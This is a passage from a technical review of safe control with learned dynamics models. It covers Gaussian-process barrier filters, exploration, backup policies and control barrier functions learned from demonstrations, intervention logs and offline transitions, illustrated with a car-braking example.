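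m₀ + w·u ≥ β s(x, u)

Here m₀ is the mean slack with no action, and w is the estimated effect of the action on h'. As before, Σ_b is the covariance matrix of the uncertain part of that effect.

The program is feasible if the matrix β²Σ_b − wwᵀ has a negative eigenvalue. With a single action, this means the estimated effect of the action is more than β times its own standard deviation (|w| > βσ_b). A stronger action then raises the mean slack faster than it raises the margin, so a strong enough action always passes. With several actions, the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue gives a direction in which a strong enough action passes.

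If all eigenvalues are positive, the margin eventually outgrows the benefit in every direction, and only moderate actions can pass. Feasibility then depends on a second condition:

(m₀, w) C⁻¹ (m₀, w)ᵀ ≥ β²

C is the covariance matrix of the whole projected residual, including the drift. The left-hand side is the square of the largest value of |m|/s over all actions, where m is the mean slack and s is its standard deviation. If this largest value is below β, no action can pass. Because it may occur at an action with a large negative slack, Castañeda and colleagues also check that m is not negative at the action that minimises β²s² − m².

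For the car at 10 m/s, suppose the two parts of the projected residual each have a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.1 and the multiplier is 2.33. The brakes deliver 80% of the command, but the nominal model assumes full strength. The table shows how one measurement changes the distance at which some action within the 5 m/s² limit still passes:

| Data at 10 m/s | Gain in mean slack per 1 m/s² of braking | Growth of the margin per 1 m/s², for hard braking | Closest distance with a permitted action |
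|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.33 | 21.2 m |
| One record of braking at 2.5 m/s² | 1.66 | 0.90 | 14.4 m |
| One record of braking at 5 m/s² | 1.62 | 0.48 | 12.7 m |
| Exact knowledge | 1.60 | 0 | 12.0 m |

With no data, braking harder increases the uncertainty more than it increases the slack. At 21.2 metres, only gentle braking at 1.7 m/s² passes the tightened condition. One record of full braking is more useful than one of gentle braking because it provides data on the action the car will need in an emergency.

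A filter can be infeasible while the car is still safe. After one record of gentle braking, no action passes at 14 metres, although the car can stop in 12.5. Conversely, at 12 metres a filter with exact knowledge permits full braking even though the car can no longer stop in time, and the condition becomes infeasible immediately afterwards. "Pointwise" in the paper's title refers to feasibility at one moment. Control theorists call a problem recursively feasible if it also stays feasible at every later moment.

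The eigenvalue condition assumes that actions can be arbitrarily strong. Under this condition, the filter in the second row of the table would count as feasible at any distance, because unlimited braking would always pass. Real brakes are limited, so the designer has to check those limits separately.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the cone program on simulated cruise control behind a car travelling at 14 m/s. The controlled car's target speed was 24 m/s, and the barrier was again the 1.8-second gap. The true car had a mass of 3,300 kg, twice the nominal model's 1,650 kg, and twice its rolling resistance. With the nominal model, the car violated the gap limit after about seven seconds.

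They fitted a Gaussian process to the data from that run and then ran the new controller until its program became infeasible, adding the new data and starting again each time. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the controller completed the whole run and behaved almost like one given the true dynamics. In every unfinished run with the new controller, the program became infeasible before the car became unsafe. Infeasibility is therefore useful as a warning, but a real car keeps moving after it occurs, unlike a simulation, which can be stopped.

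### Braking early to learn how the brakes work

Ordinary driving often does not produce the data the filter will need. A car that accelerates to its desired speed records many small pushes on the accelerator and no hard braking, so the effect of braking is most uncertain when the car reaches slower traffic and has to brake.

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, collect the missing data before the filter becomes infeasible. At every step, their algorithm computes the smallest eigenvalue of β²Σ_b − wwᵀ:

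1. If the eigenvalue is clearly negative, the filter works as usual and lets the driver's commands through when they satisfy the tightened condition.
2. If the eigenvalue rises to a threshold just below zero, the algorithm takes an action along the corresponding eigenvector, with the sign that raises h. For the car, this means braking.
3. The algorithm records how the car responds and updates the Gaussian process. This reduces the uncertainty in the direction that safety depends on.

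The algorithm also records ordinary driving at regular intervals. The exploratory braking is safe with high probability because the eigenvalue is still negative when the car brakes, so a strong enough action along the eigenvector satisfies the tightened condition.

In a test on the cruise-control problem, the car started at 20 m/s, 100 metres behind the other car, and the algorithm had no data. It kept the car safe throughout, but the exploratory braking sometimes slowed the car on an open road with no reason apparent to a passenger. When the exploratory braking was removed and only ordinary driving was recorded, the program became infeasible as the car closed the gap, and the car became unsafe. With suitable data from the start, the car stayed safe without exploratory braking.

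The accompanying theorem guarantees that the car stays in the safe set with a chosen probability. It assumes that a safe direction exists at the start, that the action appears in h', and that the barrier is valid for the true system. The cruise-control barrier is valid if wheel force is unlimited, but d − v²/10 is not valid when the brakes are weak.

The proof also requires strong enough exploratory actions. In the table above, one record of full braking leaves a variance of 0.04 in the brakes' effect. If the strongest braking were 0.5 m/s², one record would leave a variance of 0.81. A machine with weak actuators or noisy sensors may need many measurements and may not have time to take them.

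### Exploring only when the filter fails

In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) wait to explore until almost no action passes the tightened condition. Their method needs no backup controller and can start with a model that predicts no motion.

While the filter is feasible, it uses the lower confidence bound on h', which is the mean minus the margin. When no action passes, the algorithm applies the action with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the mean plus the margin. This action might be the best one available, and trying it either improves h or shows that the estimate was too optimistic. Algorithms for bandit problems, in which a player looks for the best of several slot machines, choose actions in a similar way.

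If the effects of the car's pedals are unknown at the start, full acceleration and full braking have the same upper bound, so the algorithm may first try accelerating towards the wall. Capone and colleagues therefore keep a safety margin: they assume that the true system always has an action that satisfies the barrier condition by at least ε, and their filter requires a margin of ε/2. They also bound the number of measurements needed before the filter becomes feasible again.

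Each measurement uses up some of the reserve, so measurements must be taken in quick succession. At 10 m/s, full acceleration makes the car's h fall by 20 metres per second. Ten failed attempts of one millisecond each would use up 20 centimetres, and ten attempts of a tenth of a second each would use up far more than the car has. Capone and colleagues explain that frequent sampling makes the method safe, although the inequality printed in their theorem is reversed, requiring the sampling interval to be longer than a limit instead of shorter.

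If the sampling rate is high enough, the theorem guarantees safety with a chosen probability, even when actions are limited. Capone and colleagues tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, and it kept both systems safe without any initial data.

The assumption about ε is hard to satisfy. The car's barrier d − v²/10 fails it even with perfect brakes, because full braking on the boundary leaves no margin. A barrier that assumes weaker brakes helps while the car is moving, but when the car is stopped against the wall, h' is zero however the pedals are pressed. The size of β is another obstacle, because the theorem sets β using the maximum information gain.

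### Dropping old data

A filter that keeps collecting data eventually has too much to process between two control steps. Gutierrez and Hoagg keep the number of data points in the Gaussian process fixed, at 100 in their examples. Half describe the machine's recent surroundings, and the other half retain information about states it may return to.

For each new measurement, the algorithm removes an old one in two steps. It first finds the point in the recent half that least influences the prediction at the current state and moves it to the other half. It then deletes the point in that other half that is most similar to the rest of the data, since that point adds the least information. Updating the previous calculation instead of starting again reduces the computing time from cubic to quadratic in the number of points.

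The error bound remains valid when the algorithm drops data, because it holds for any set of measurements as long as its assumptions hold. The algorithm computes the bound from the remaining points, so the band widens where data were removed. In the earlier example, 100 identical readings of the car's residual gave a band of ±0.32 m/s². If the algorithm dropped 99 of them, the band would return to ±0.61 m/s² and still contain the true value. But the wider band requires a larger margin, which may make the filter infeasible in a state where it used to work.

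The bound can be wrong when the residual changes over time, however carefully the algorithm chooses which points to drop. If the brakes wear down during the drive, for example, some of the preserved points describe the brakes before the wear, but the bound is computed as if they described the brakes' current condition.

Gutierrez and Hoagg simulated a pendulum with unknown friction and a wheeled robot among four obstacles on a slope. Both stayed safe with the updated model and with the initial error bound, but with the initial bound the robot's filter intervened permanently and degraded the robot's performance.

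These tests do not show that the filter works with limited actuators. The pendulum's initial margin was about 1,000 rad/s², which takes 11 newton-metres of torque to overcome. That is more than thirty times the cap on the desired torque, but the filter had no such cap.

### Relaxing the condition

The simplest fallback is to let the filter break the condition at a price. The designer adds a slack variable δ, which is the amount by which h' may fall short, and penalises it:

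minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + pδ², subject to h' ≥ −α(h) − δ and the limits on u

With the slack term δ, the problem has a solution whenever the actuator limits permit any action. Filters in the style of *Control Barrier Functions* often include such a term, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses one while keeping the actuator limits strict. Forward invariance is then guaranteed only while δ is zero.

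δ can be positive even when the strict condition is feasible. Suppose the car has perfect brakes and is at 15 metres and 10 m/s, where the strict condition requires braking of 2.5 m/s². If the driver wants to coast and p = 1, the relaxed filter brakes at only 2 m/s², because a shortfall of 1 adds less to the objective than braking harder would. With p = 100 it brakes at 2.49 m/s². A designer who relaxes the condition should therefore use a large penalty, or first check whether the strict problem has a solution.

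If the designer can prove that δ never exceeds some value, input-to-state safety still limits how far the machine can leave the safe set, as long as its actuators are strong enough to bring it back.

Gutierrez and Hoagg use a slack variable that preserves the guarantee. They multiply it by the barrier:

h' + α(h) + δh ≥ 0

The margin for model error is subtracted from the left-hand side. The extra term temporarily makes α steeper, which lets h fall faster inside the safe set. On the boundary h is zero, so the term vanishes and the original condition applies. With weak brakes, this can postpone infeasibility without preventing it. At 11 metres and 10 m/s, full braking passes with δ = 1, but if the car reaches the boundary at that speed, the filter again requires braking at 6.25 m/s².

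Another option is to reduce the margin, as Kumar and colleagues did by lowering the multiplier until some action passed. The filter still provides a probability bound for that step, but a weaker one than the designer specified. This approach also tends to lower the multiplier most in the states where the model is most uncertain.

### Switching to a backup policy

A backup policy is a simple controller that carries out a manoeuvre like the F-16's return to level flight. The machine always stays able to switch to this controller, so it never depends on finding a new safe action at the last moment.

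In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a backup policy to protect a reinforcement-learning agent while it learns. Before each action, they predict what would happen if the agent took that action once and then the backup policy took over for a fixed number of steps. The Gaussian process gives a region of likely states for each step. If all these regions lie in the safe set and the last one lies inside a region that the backup policy never leaves, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

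The car's backup policy is full braking, and the region the car never leaves under that policy is a standstill on a level road. If the car is 13 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, coasting for a tenth of a second would leave 12 metres, but a program that has learned how weak the brakes are predicts that the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. The program rejects coasting and brakes immediately, so the car stops half a metre from the wall. The prediction uses the learned dynamics all the way to the standstill, which avoids the error built into a fixed barrier such as d − v²/10.

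Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks and compared it with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO-Lag), two learning methods that limit violations only on average. These methods know nothing about the dynamics and have no backup policy, so the comparison favours the shield. Each cell gives the average return and the probability of staying safe at the end of training, over five runs:

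| Task | With backup policy | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart that has to reach a target speed | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Passing an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Hopping on one leg | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

The agent with the backup policy was safe in all ten tasks at the end of training. Early in training it was sometimes unsafe, because the Gaussian process had too little data to predict its own errors well. In the hopping task, however, the robot was safe only because the backup policy intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the learned policy never controlled it. The return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright.

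The method guarantees safety with a chosen probability under three main assumptions: the model's error bands are correct, the predicted states are close to normally distributed, and the backup policy keeps the real machine inside its final region. The last assumption requires some knowledge of the dynamics before learning begins. The assumption is easy to meet for a stationary car but hard for a hopping robot. Goodall and Belardinelli expect complex machines to need better backup policies that work over larger regions.

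Backup policies can also be part of a barrier function, as on the F-16. Zhao and colleagues describe how such barriers keep the quadratic program feasible under actuator limits, because the backup action is always available. Some later versions surround the predicted path with a tube that covers the model error, so the program remains feasible as long as the true path stays inside the tube.

### Handing control to a person

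A person may have information that is missing from the model, for example that a garage replaced the brakes that morning. This can help when the filter is infeasible only because it lacks data, but not when the machine is physically unable to avoid failure.

The person also needs time to react. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a car coasting at 10 m/s travels 15 metres in that time and then needs another 12.5 to stop. The filter would therefore have to hand over at 27.5 metres, well before it becomes infeasible even with no data. If the car instead brakes fully while it waits, it slows to 4 m/s by the time the driver takes over, and most of the braking is already done.

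Handing control to a person gives no formal guarantee unless the designer can bound the person's reaction time and predict what they will do. The guarantee has to come from the backup policy that runs until they respond.

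## Learning the barrier from demonstrations and interventions with an imperfect model

When engineers can't write down the barrier function h, they can fit it to recordings of a skilled operator, but they still need a model of the dynamics to compute its time derivative h'.

### Fitting a barrier to expert trajectories

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, assume that f and g are known exactly. Their data are pairs of a state x_i and the action u_i that the expert took there. Each recorded state also represents the states in a ball of radius ε around it, and together these balls form the region D that the data cover.

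Experts avoid unsafe states, so the data contain no unsafe examples. Robey and colleagues create them artificially. They surround D with a thin layer and treat every state in the layer as unsafe, whether or not it really is. They then look for the function h with the smallest norm, a measure of its size and roughness, that satisfies three constraints:

- h(x_i) ≥ γ_safe at the recorded states, except those close to the layer.
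- h(x_j) ≤ −γ_unsafe at sample points in the layer.
- q(x_i, u_i) ≥ γ_dyn at every recorded state and action.

Here q(x, u) = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) is the slack in the barrier condition, and the three γ are positive margins that the designer chooses. The constraint on q uses only the expert's action because a valid barrier needs just one suitable action at each state, and the expert's action proves that one exists.

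If α is linear and h is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the problem is convex and standard solvers find the best h. When h is a neural network, Robey and colleagues add a penalty for each violated constraint and train by gradient descent, so some violations may remain.

### From sample points to every state

The constraints hold at a finite number of points, and the guarantee has to hold between them too. This is the purpose of the margins. Let L_h be a Lipschitz constant of h, and suppose every state in the unsafe layer lies within ε_N of a sample. At the sample, h is at most −γ_unsafe, and over a distance of ε_N it can rise by at most L_h·ε_N. So h is negative throughout the layer if L_h·ε_N is less than γ_unsafe. The same argument applies to the other two constraints, with L_q as a Lipschitz constant of q for a fixed action:

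| Condition | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| ε_N < γ_unsafe / L_h | h is negative everywhere in the layer |
| ε ≤ γ_safe / L_h | h is zero or positive around every safe sample |
| ε ≤ γ_dyn / L_q | every state in D has an action that satisfies the barrier condition |

If all three conditions hold and D lies outside the failure set, h is a valid barrier on D. The certified set then lies inside D.

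The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving ε takes about four times as many samples with two variables and 64 times as many with six. The conditions are also hard to check when h is a neural network, because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and simple upper bounds are loose. L_q also depends on how fast the gradient of h changes, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound that rate except sampling.

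Robey and colleagues verified every condition for a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, neither of which may exceed 1. The expert data formed a ring around the origin, with every state in the ring within 0.017 of a sample. The certified set was a narrower ring, from a radius of about 0.23 to 0.40, covering about half the area of the data. The centre of the ring counted as unsafe only because the expert had never been there. They therefore suggest leaving out the artificial unsafe points in any region that the system can leave only by passing through the certified set. In their simulations, runs that started outside the certified ring moved into it, even from states where the guarantee does not apply.

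A harder test involved two simulated aircraft, with six state variables in total, that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One data set came from 400 runs of a controller with a hand-derived barrier, and the other from people steering both aircraft in a browser simulation. Barriers learned from either data set kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested. Without a barrier, all of these positions would have led to a collision. In this test, Robey and colleagues used the known minimum distance to obtain the unsafe samples, and they report no check of the three conditions.

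### Adding model error

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, drop the assumption of exact dynamics. Their method takes these inputs:

- Demonstrations, each consisting of a sensor reading and the expert's action.
- A nominal model f̂ and ĝ, with a bound Δ_F on the error in the drift and a bound Δ_G on the error in the action gain.
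- A state estimator, which converts sensor readings such as camera images into a state, with a bound Δ_X on its error.

The slack becomes:

q(x, u) = ∇h(x) · (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + α(h(x)) − ‖∇h(x)‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖)

The last term is a worst-case margin, part of which grows with the size of the action. For the car, suppose a slope changes the acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² and the actual braking may differ from the command by 10%. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, ‖∇h‖ is 2.24, and the filter requires braking of 3.44 m/s² instead of the 2.5 m/s² required without the margin.

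Lindemann and colleagues also correct for state error by subtracting Δ_X times a Lipschitz constant of this whole expression, a method they take from measurement-robust barriers. They call h a robust output control barrier function if there is always a permitted action that keeps the result at or above zero. If a controller always picks such an action and its output varies continuously with the sensor reading, every system within the error bounds stays inside the certified set.

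The optimisation problem for learning h is the same as before, but with the new q. The conditions on the unsafe layer and the safe samples do not change. In the condition on the dynamics, a multiple of ε + Δ_X replaces ε. Δ_X appears because the recorded states are estimates, and more data can shrink ε but not Δ_X.

The unsafe layer is hard to sample when there are many state variables, so the method takes the unsafe points from the edge of the expert data. For each recorded state, it counts how many other states have that state among their k nearest neighbours. States at the edge of the data usually have low counts, so the method relabels states with counts below a threshold as unsafe. This means it labels some states as unsafe even though the expert was safe there.

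Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2024) point out in the journal version of *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions From Safe Expert Demonstrations* that the optimisation problem may have no solution if the error bounds are too large, because an expert's action may be good enough for the real system but not for the worst one the bounds allow.

### Lane keeping in a driving simulator

The 2021 study tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. The state was the car's speed, an internal variable of its speed controller, its sideways distance from a reference path, and its angle to that path. The action was the tangent of the steering angle. Lindemann and colleagues fitted the speed model to data, used a standard geometric model for the steering, and set Δ_F and Δ_G to 0.1. With this Δ_G, they assumed that the effect of steering was known to within about 5% at the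 speed controller's target of 20 km/h.

The expert was a conventional controller with access to the exact state, and the training data came from a left turn. The margins were γ_safe = γ_unsafe = 0.05 and γ_dyn = 0.01. The edge detection relabelled 40% of the safe points as unsafe. The barrier was a neural network with two layers of 32 and 16 neurons. At each step, the controller applied the smallest steering action that kept q at or above zero, so the barrier alone had to keep the car in its lane.

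Lindemann and colleagues compared the car's largest sideways deviation with the expert's across many starting positions. When the exact state was available, one run on an unfamiliar course ended in a collision. In another version, an image-recognition network used dashboard camera images to estimate the sideways distance, with Δ_X set to 0.1. The car's performance then differed more from the expert's on both the training course and the unfamiliar one. They plot the results for each starting position but give no failure rate.

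The experiment does not show that the theorem's conditions can be met for a car. In the 2024 version, the researchers report that they had difficulty satisfying all the constraints and conditions, so they adjusted the settings until the car behaved satisfactorily. In the camera version, the condition on the dynamics is strict. With the published values γ_dyn = 0.01 and Δ_X = 0.1, q may change by at most 0.1 per unit of change in the state, even with unlimited data.

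Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, later tested the method on four simulated tasks. They compared it with their own method, which starts from a reference controller that ignores safety. States that this controller would visit but the expert avoids count as unsafe. A third barrier learned from the true labels. Each cell gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and the share that reached the goal:

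| Task | Lindemann and colleagues | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that sets its velocity directly | 0%, 9.8% | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0%, 95.0% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3%, 6.4% | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0%, 0% | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% |

All the methods had the correct dynamics, so model error cannot explain the differences. On the pendulum, the edge detection relabelled safe states near the upright position as unsafe, even though they were in the middle of the data. The poor results for the car and the quadrotor may also be due to the demonstrations, which started from a small range of states for each system. Yang and Sibai were testing a competitor to their own method, but the gap is large.

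### Steep barriers, model error and the density of the data

The margin for model error is proportional to ‖∇h‖, so a steeper barrier needs a larger margin. But h has to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe between the safe samples and the unsafe layer, so it has to be steep where the band between them is thin.

The settings from the driving experiment show the conflict. Between the two kinds of samples, h has to fall by 0.1. Ignoring the steering term, the margin is 0.1 times the slope. Consider a safe sample where h is exactly 0.05:

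| Width of the band | Slope of h | Margin | What the expert's action must achieve there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | h falls by at most 0.02 per second |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | h rises by at least 0.06 per second |

The expert may drive slowly towards the boundary if the band is wide, but must already be moving away from it if the band is thin.

Rescaling h does not help, because multiplying h and all three γ by ten makes both the margin and α(h) ten times larger. Whether the margin exceeds α(h) depends on the distance z to the boundary. When z is small, h is roughly the slope times z. With α(h) = h, the margin is therefore larger than α(h) wherever z is less than the error bound, however steep h is. At those states, the expert's action has to make up the difference. Robey and colleagues accordingly advise that demonstrations should show how to move away from unsafe states.

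The braking car shows what this costs. Suppose the expert brakes at the full 5 m/s² near the wall, and the model's acceleration may be wrong by up to Δ. The barrier is h = d − v²/(2b), where b is the deceleration that h assumes. On the boundary, the slack under the expert's action is:

q = v((5 − Δ)/b − 1)

This is positive only if b is less than 5 − Δ. To cover the gaps between samples, it also has to be at least ε·L_q. The table applies this condition at 10 m/s, with α(h) = h and ε measured in metres and metres per second together:

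| Error bound Δ (m/s²) | Shortest certified distance, unlimited data | Shortest certified distance, ε = 0.5 | ε needed to certify 12.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 m | 11.2 m | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 10.9 m | 12.2 m | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 11.9 m | 13.5 m | 0.19 |

With the same data, a larger model error gives a smaller certified set. If the error grows from 0 to 0.8 m/s², the designer needs about 29 times as many samples to keep the set from shrinking. At an error of 1 m/s², the designer cannot certify 12.5 metres with any slack, however many samples are collected.

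The calculation is favourable to the method in two ways. It covers only one speed, but the slack shrinks in proportion to v, so the required density grows without limit as the car comes to a stop. It also assumes an expert who brakes at full force. Demonstrations from a driver who never brakes harder than 3 m/s² support only b < 3 − Δ, so even with a perfect model the barrier must allow at least 16.7 metres for stopping from 10 m/s, although the car could stop in 10 metres.

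### What an intervention log contains

Demonstrations require an expert to control the machine throughout, whereas interventions require only a supervisor who takes over from a learning agent when necessary. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) uses the term "learning from interventions" for training on intervention data. These data record the state, the action and who was in control at each moment.

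Long stretches without a takeover supply safe states that the agent visits, which may differ from those an expert would choose. Takeovers supply states near the boundary of what the person will tolerate, which expert demonstrations rarely contain. The person's actions just after a takeover show how to move away from danger, as the constraint on q requires.

The log also supplies transitions for fitting the dynamics, and takeovers help separate the drift error from the gain error. The agent may be coasting at 10 m/s when the person brakes at full force, so the log contains two very different actions at almost the same speed. For the car with worn brakes on a slope, the residual is 0.5 m/s² while coasting and 1.5 m/s² under full braking. Dividing the difference of 1 m/s² by the 5 m/s² change in the command gives the gain error of 0.2. But if the barrier is learned from the same log, a flaw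 in the log can cause errors in both the barrier and the dynamics model.

### Where a log breaks the theorem's assumptions

The theorem of Lindemann and colleagues assumes that the machine can stay safe from every recorded state. A late takeover violates this assumption. For example, if a driver takes over 9 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, a crash is already unavoidable. If the states before the impact are labelled as safe, the optimiser cannot find a valid barrier because none exists.

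Such states can be common enough to matter. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) labels simulated states at racing speed by testing whether any manoeuvre from a library still avoids a collision. Of the states not yet in collision, 2.60% could no longer avoid one. The paper concludes that a barrier trained only on collision labels is wrong in the states where errors have the worst consequences.

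In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) leave uncertain states unlabelled at first. When a simulated run ends in a collision, they label the collision state as unsafe and leave the nine steps before it, which span 1.8 seconds, unlabelled. During training, their method uses the dynamics to predict where the safest known action would lead from each unlabelled state. It labels the unlabelled state as safe only if the current barrier classifies the predicted state as safe and the predicted state resembles the training data. States in the seconds before a takeover could be treated the same way.

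Early takeovers, by contrast, mark safe states as unsafe, which makes the certified set smaller but not dangerous. Using a small library of manoeuvres has a similar effect. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, a library with a single manoeuvre classified 6.53% of the states as lost, compared with 2.61% for a library of eighteen.

Inconsistent takeovers can make the labels contradict each other. Suppose a driver always decides to take over 25 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, but needs between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds to react. The log then shows takeovers between 20 and 10 metres from the wall. If one run marks 20 metres as unsafe while another passes 15 metres without a takeover, h has to rise as the car approaches the wall. The optimiser will either find no solution or produce a barrier in which states closer to the wall count as safer. People also react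 to things the recorded state may leave out, such as a child on the pavement, so the same recorded state can be labelled safe on one day and unsafe on another.

The constraint on q causes a different problem because it uses the recorded action. At the moment of takeover, that is the agent's action, which the person has just rejected. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, for example, h is 2 and falls by 10 per second if the agent coasts, so q is −8. The state is safe, and full braking would give q = 2, but the barrier condition appears to fail there when q is computed from the logged action.

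An engineer can replace the agent's action with the person's first response, although the state has changed slightly by then. Yu and colleagues instead train a second network to propose the safest action at each state and apply the barrier condition to that action. This is closer to the definition of a barrier, which requires only that the best permitted action satisfies the condition. It also lets them use data from poor controllers. In their simulations, the standard approach did worse when several controllers had generated the data. But the log does not record how the machine would have responded to the proposed action, so the result depends on the model.

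Finally, the density conditions require samples throughout the region being certified, but a log is densest where the agent usually drives. Covering speeds up to 30 m/s and distances up to 100 metres with ε = 0.5 takes at least 3,800 well-spaced states. A good supervisor also keeps the machine away from the boundary, so the log has few samples where the constraint on q is hardest to satisfy and the data matter most.

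### Existing work on interventions

A brief literature search found no published method that fits a barrier function to a log of human takeovers, but several methods solve part of the problem.

One approach trains a classifier instead of a barrier. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018) that uses human interaction to train a network to detect unsafe states. When the network detects one, a policy learned from demonstrations takes over. Such a classifier can signal when to hand over control, but its training does not check that some action will keep the machine within the states it classifies as safe. Robey and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier barrier built from a classifier.

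In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier while an agent practises. Their method needs only the expert's states, not the actions, and treats all of the agent's own states as unsafe. A penalty on the gradient keeps the barrier from becoming too steep. The method avoids the problem of rejected actions, but its labelling would waste most of an intervention log because the agent is usually safe in such a log.

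The closest applied work is *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026). An operator steers a flying robot with a joystick-like device that pushes back when a barrier filter would change the command. Afterwards, the operator watches a replay and rates how strong the push should have been at a few moments. A Gaussian process interpolates between these ratings, and an optimiser adjusts the filter's response to match.

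The optimiser changes only the two gains that correspond to α in the barrier condition, so it learns when and how strongly to intervene. The barrier function stays as the designer wrote it. The robot still follows the operator's command, so the learned filter is advisory and does not enforce safety.

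## Using or avoiding the learned model when training the barrier

A learned model of the dynamics can introduce errors at two points. The designer may use it to predict where each state leads when training the barrier, and the filter may also use it to compute h' at every control step.

Suppose the car's brakes deliver 80% of the commanded deceleration, but the learned model predicts 100%. A barrier trained with this model is d − v²/10 instead of the correct d − v²/8, so it certifies some states from which the car cannot stop in time. If the barrier is correct and only the filter uses the wrong model, the filter brakes too gently. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, it commands 3 m/s², but satisfying the true barrier condition requires a command of 3.75 m/s².

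Model errors can also build up more in training than in the filter. An error in the filter affects one control step, because the next step starts from a new measurement of the car's state. In training, the value of a state depends on the predicted value of the next state, which depends on the one after it, so small errors can add up over a whole manoeuvre. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the wrong model's speed is off by only 0.1 m/s, but the stopping distance it predicts from 10 m/s is 2.5 metres too short.

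### Training on recorded transitions

Tayal and colleagues keep the model out of training. Their data consist of transitions, each with a state x, an action u and the next state x⁺. They also need a function ℓ(x) that is negative in the failure set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Their barrier B satisfies a backward recursion:

B(x) = min{ℓ(x), max B(x⁺)}

The maximum is over the permitted actions, so B(x) is the lowest value of ℓ that the machine will reach if it acts as well as possible from now on. The recursion comes from the equation used in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It replaces the derivative of B with the difference between successive values, so f and g no longer appear.

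For the car, ℓ is the distance d. Suppose the car has good brakes, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and B already equals d − v²/10 at the next states. From 15 metres and 10 m/s, full braking leads to a state where B is 5, braking at 2.5 m/s² to one where it is 4.5, and coasting to one where it is 4. The recursion takes the largest of these values, 5, which is also the value of d − v²/10 at the current state. With transitions from a car with worn brakes, the same recursion gives d − v²/8 without an estimate of brake strength.

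The recursion also has useless solutions. If B is −100 everywhere and ℓ is never that low, both sides equal −100. Tayal and colleagues exclude such solutions with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

target = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max B(x⁺)}

The discount gives less weight to the distant future, so the barrier overestimates safety. Tayal and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and simulate their vehicle in steps of 0.01 seconds. With these settings, the car at 9 metres and 10 m/s would get a value above 3, although it can no longer avoid the wall. With γ = 0.9999, the value would be about −0.9, close to the correct −1. The effect should be smaller for their vehicle, because a collision becomes unavoidable only about 0.7 seconds before impact.

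The maximum is a bigger problem, because a transition shows the outcome of only one action. Finding the outcomes of the others would require a model, and the maximum would favour whichever action has the most overestimated outcome. Tayal and colleagues therefore drop the maximum, use the recorded next state, and fit B with an expectile loss:

L(y) = |τ − 1(y < 0)| y²

Here y is the target minus B(x), and 1(y < 0) equals 1 if y is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this is ordinary least squares, and B reflects the average recorded action. With τ = 0.9, the loss weights an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so B moves towards the best recorded outcomes. If three runs pass through the same state with targets of 5, 4.5 and 4, the fitted value is 4.5 with τ = 0.5, 4.86 with τ = 0.9 and 4.99 with τ = 0.99.

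This loss does not distinguish outcomes caused by good actions from those caused by luck. If a headwind slowed the car in one run, the loss with a high τ counts that result as achievable by braking. In tests on three simulated robots with less predictable data, raising τ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the score for safety violations from 0 to between 0.02 and 0.27 and reduced the reward.

A separate network learns f and g from the same transitions. Only the filter uses this network, to compute how fast B changes under each action.

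### The comparison on a simulated vehicle

To test this design, Tayal and colleagues simulated a vehicle that drives at a constant 0.6 units per second and steers by choosing a turn rate of up to 1 radian per second. It had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.2 in the middle of a 2-by-2 square. The training data came from 1,500 runs with random steering. A controller that imitated these data proposed the actions, and without a filter it was safe in 49% of episodes.

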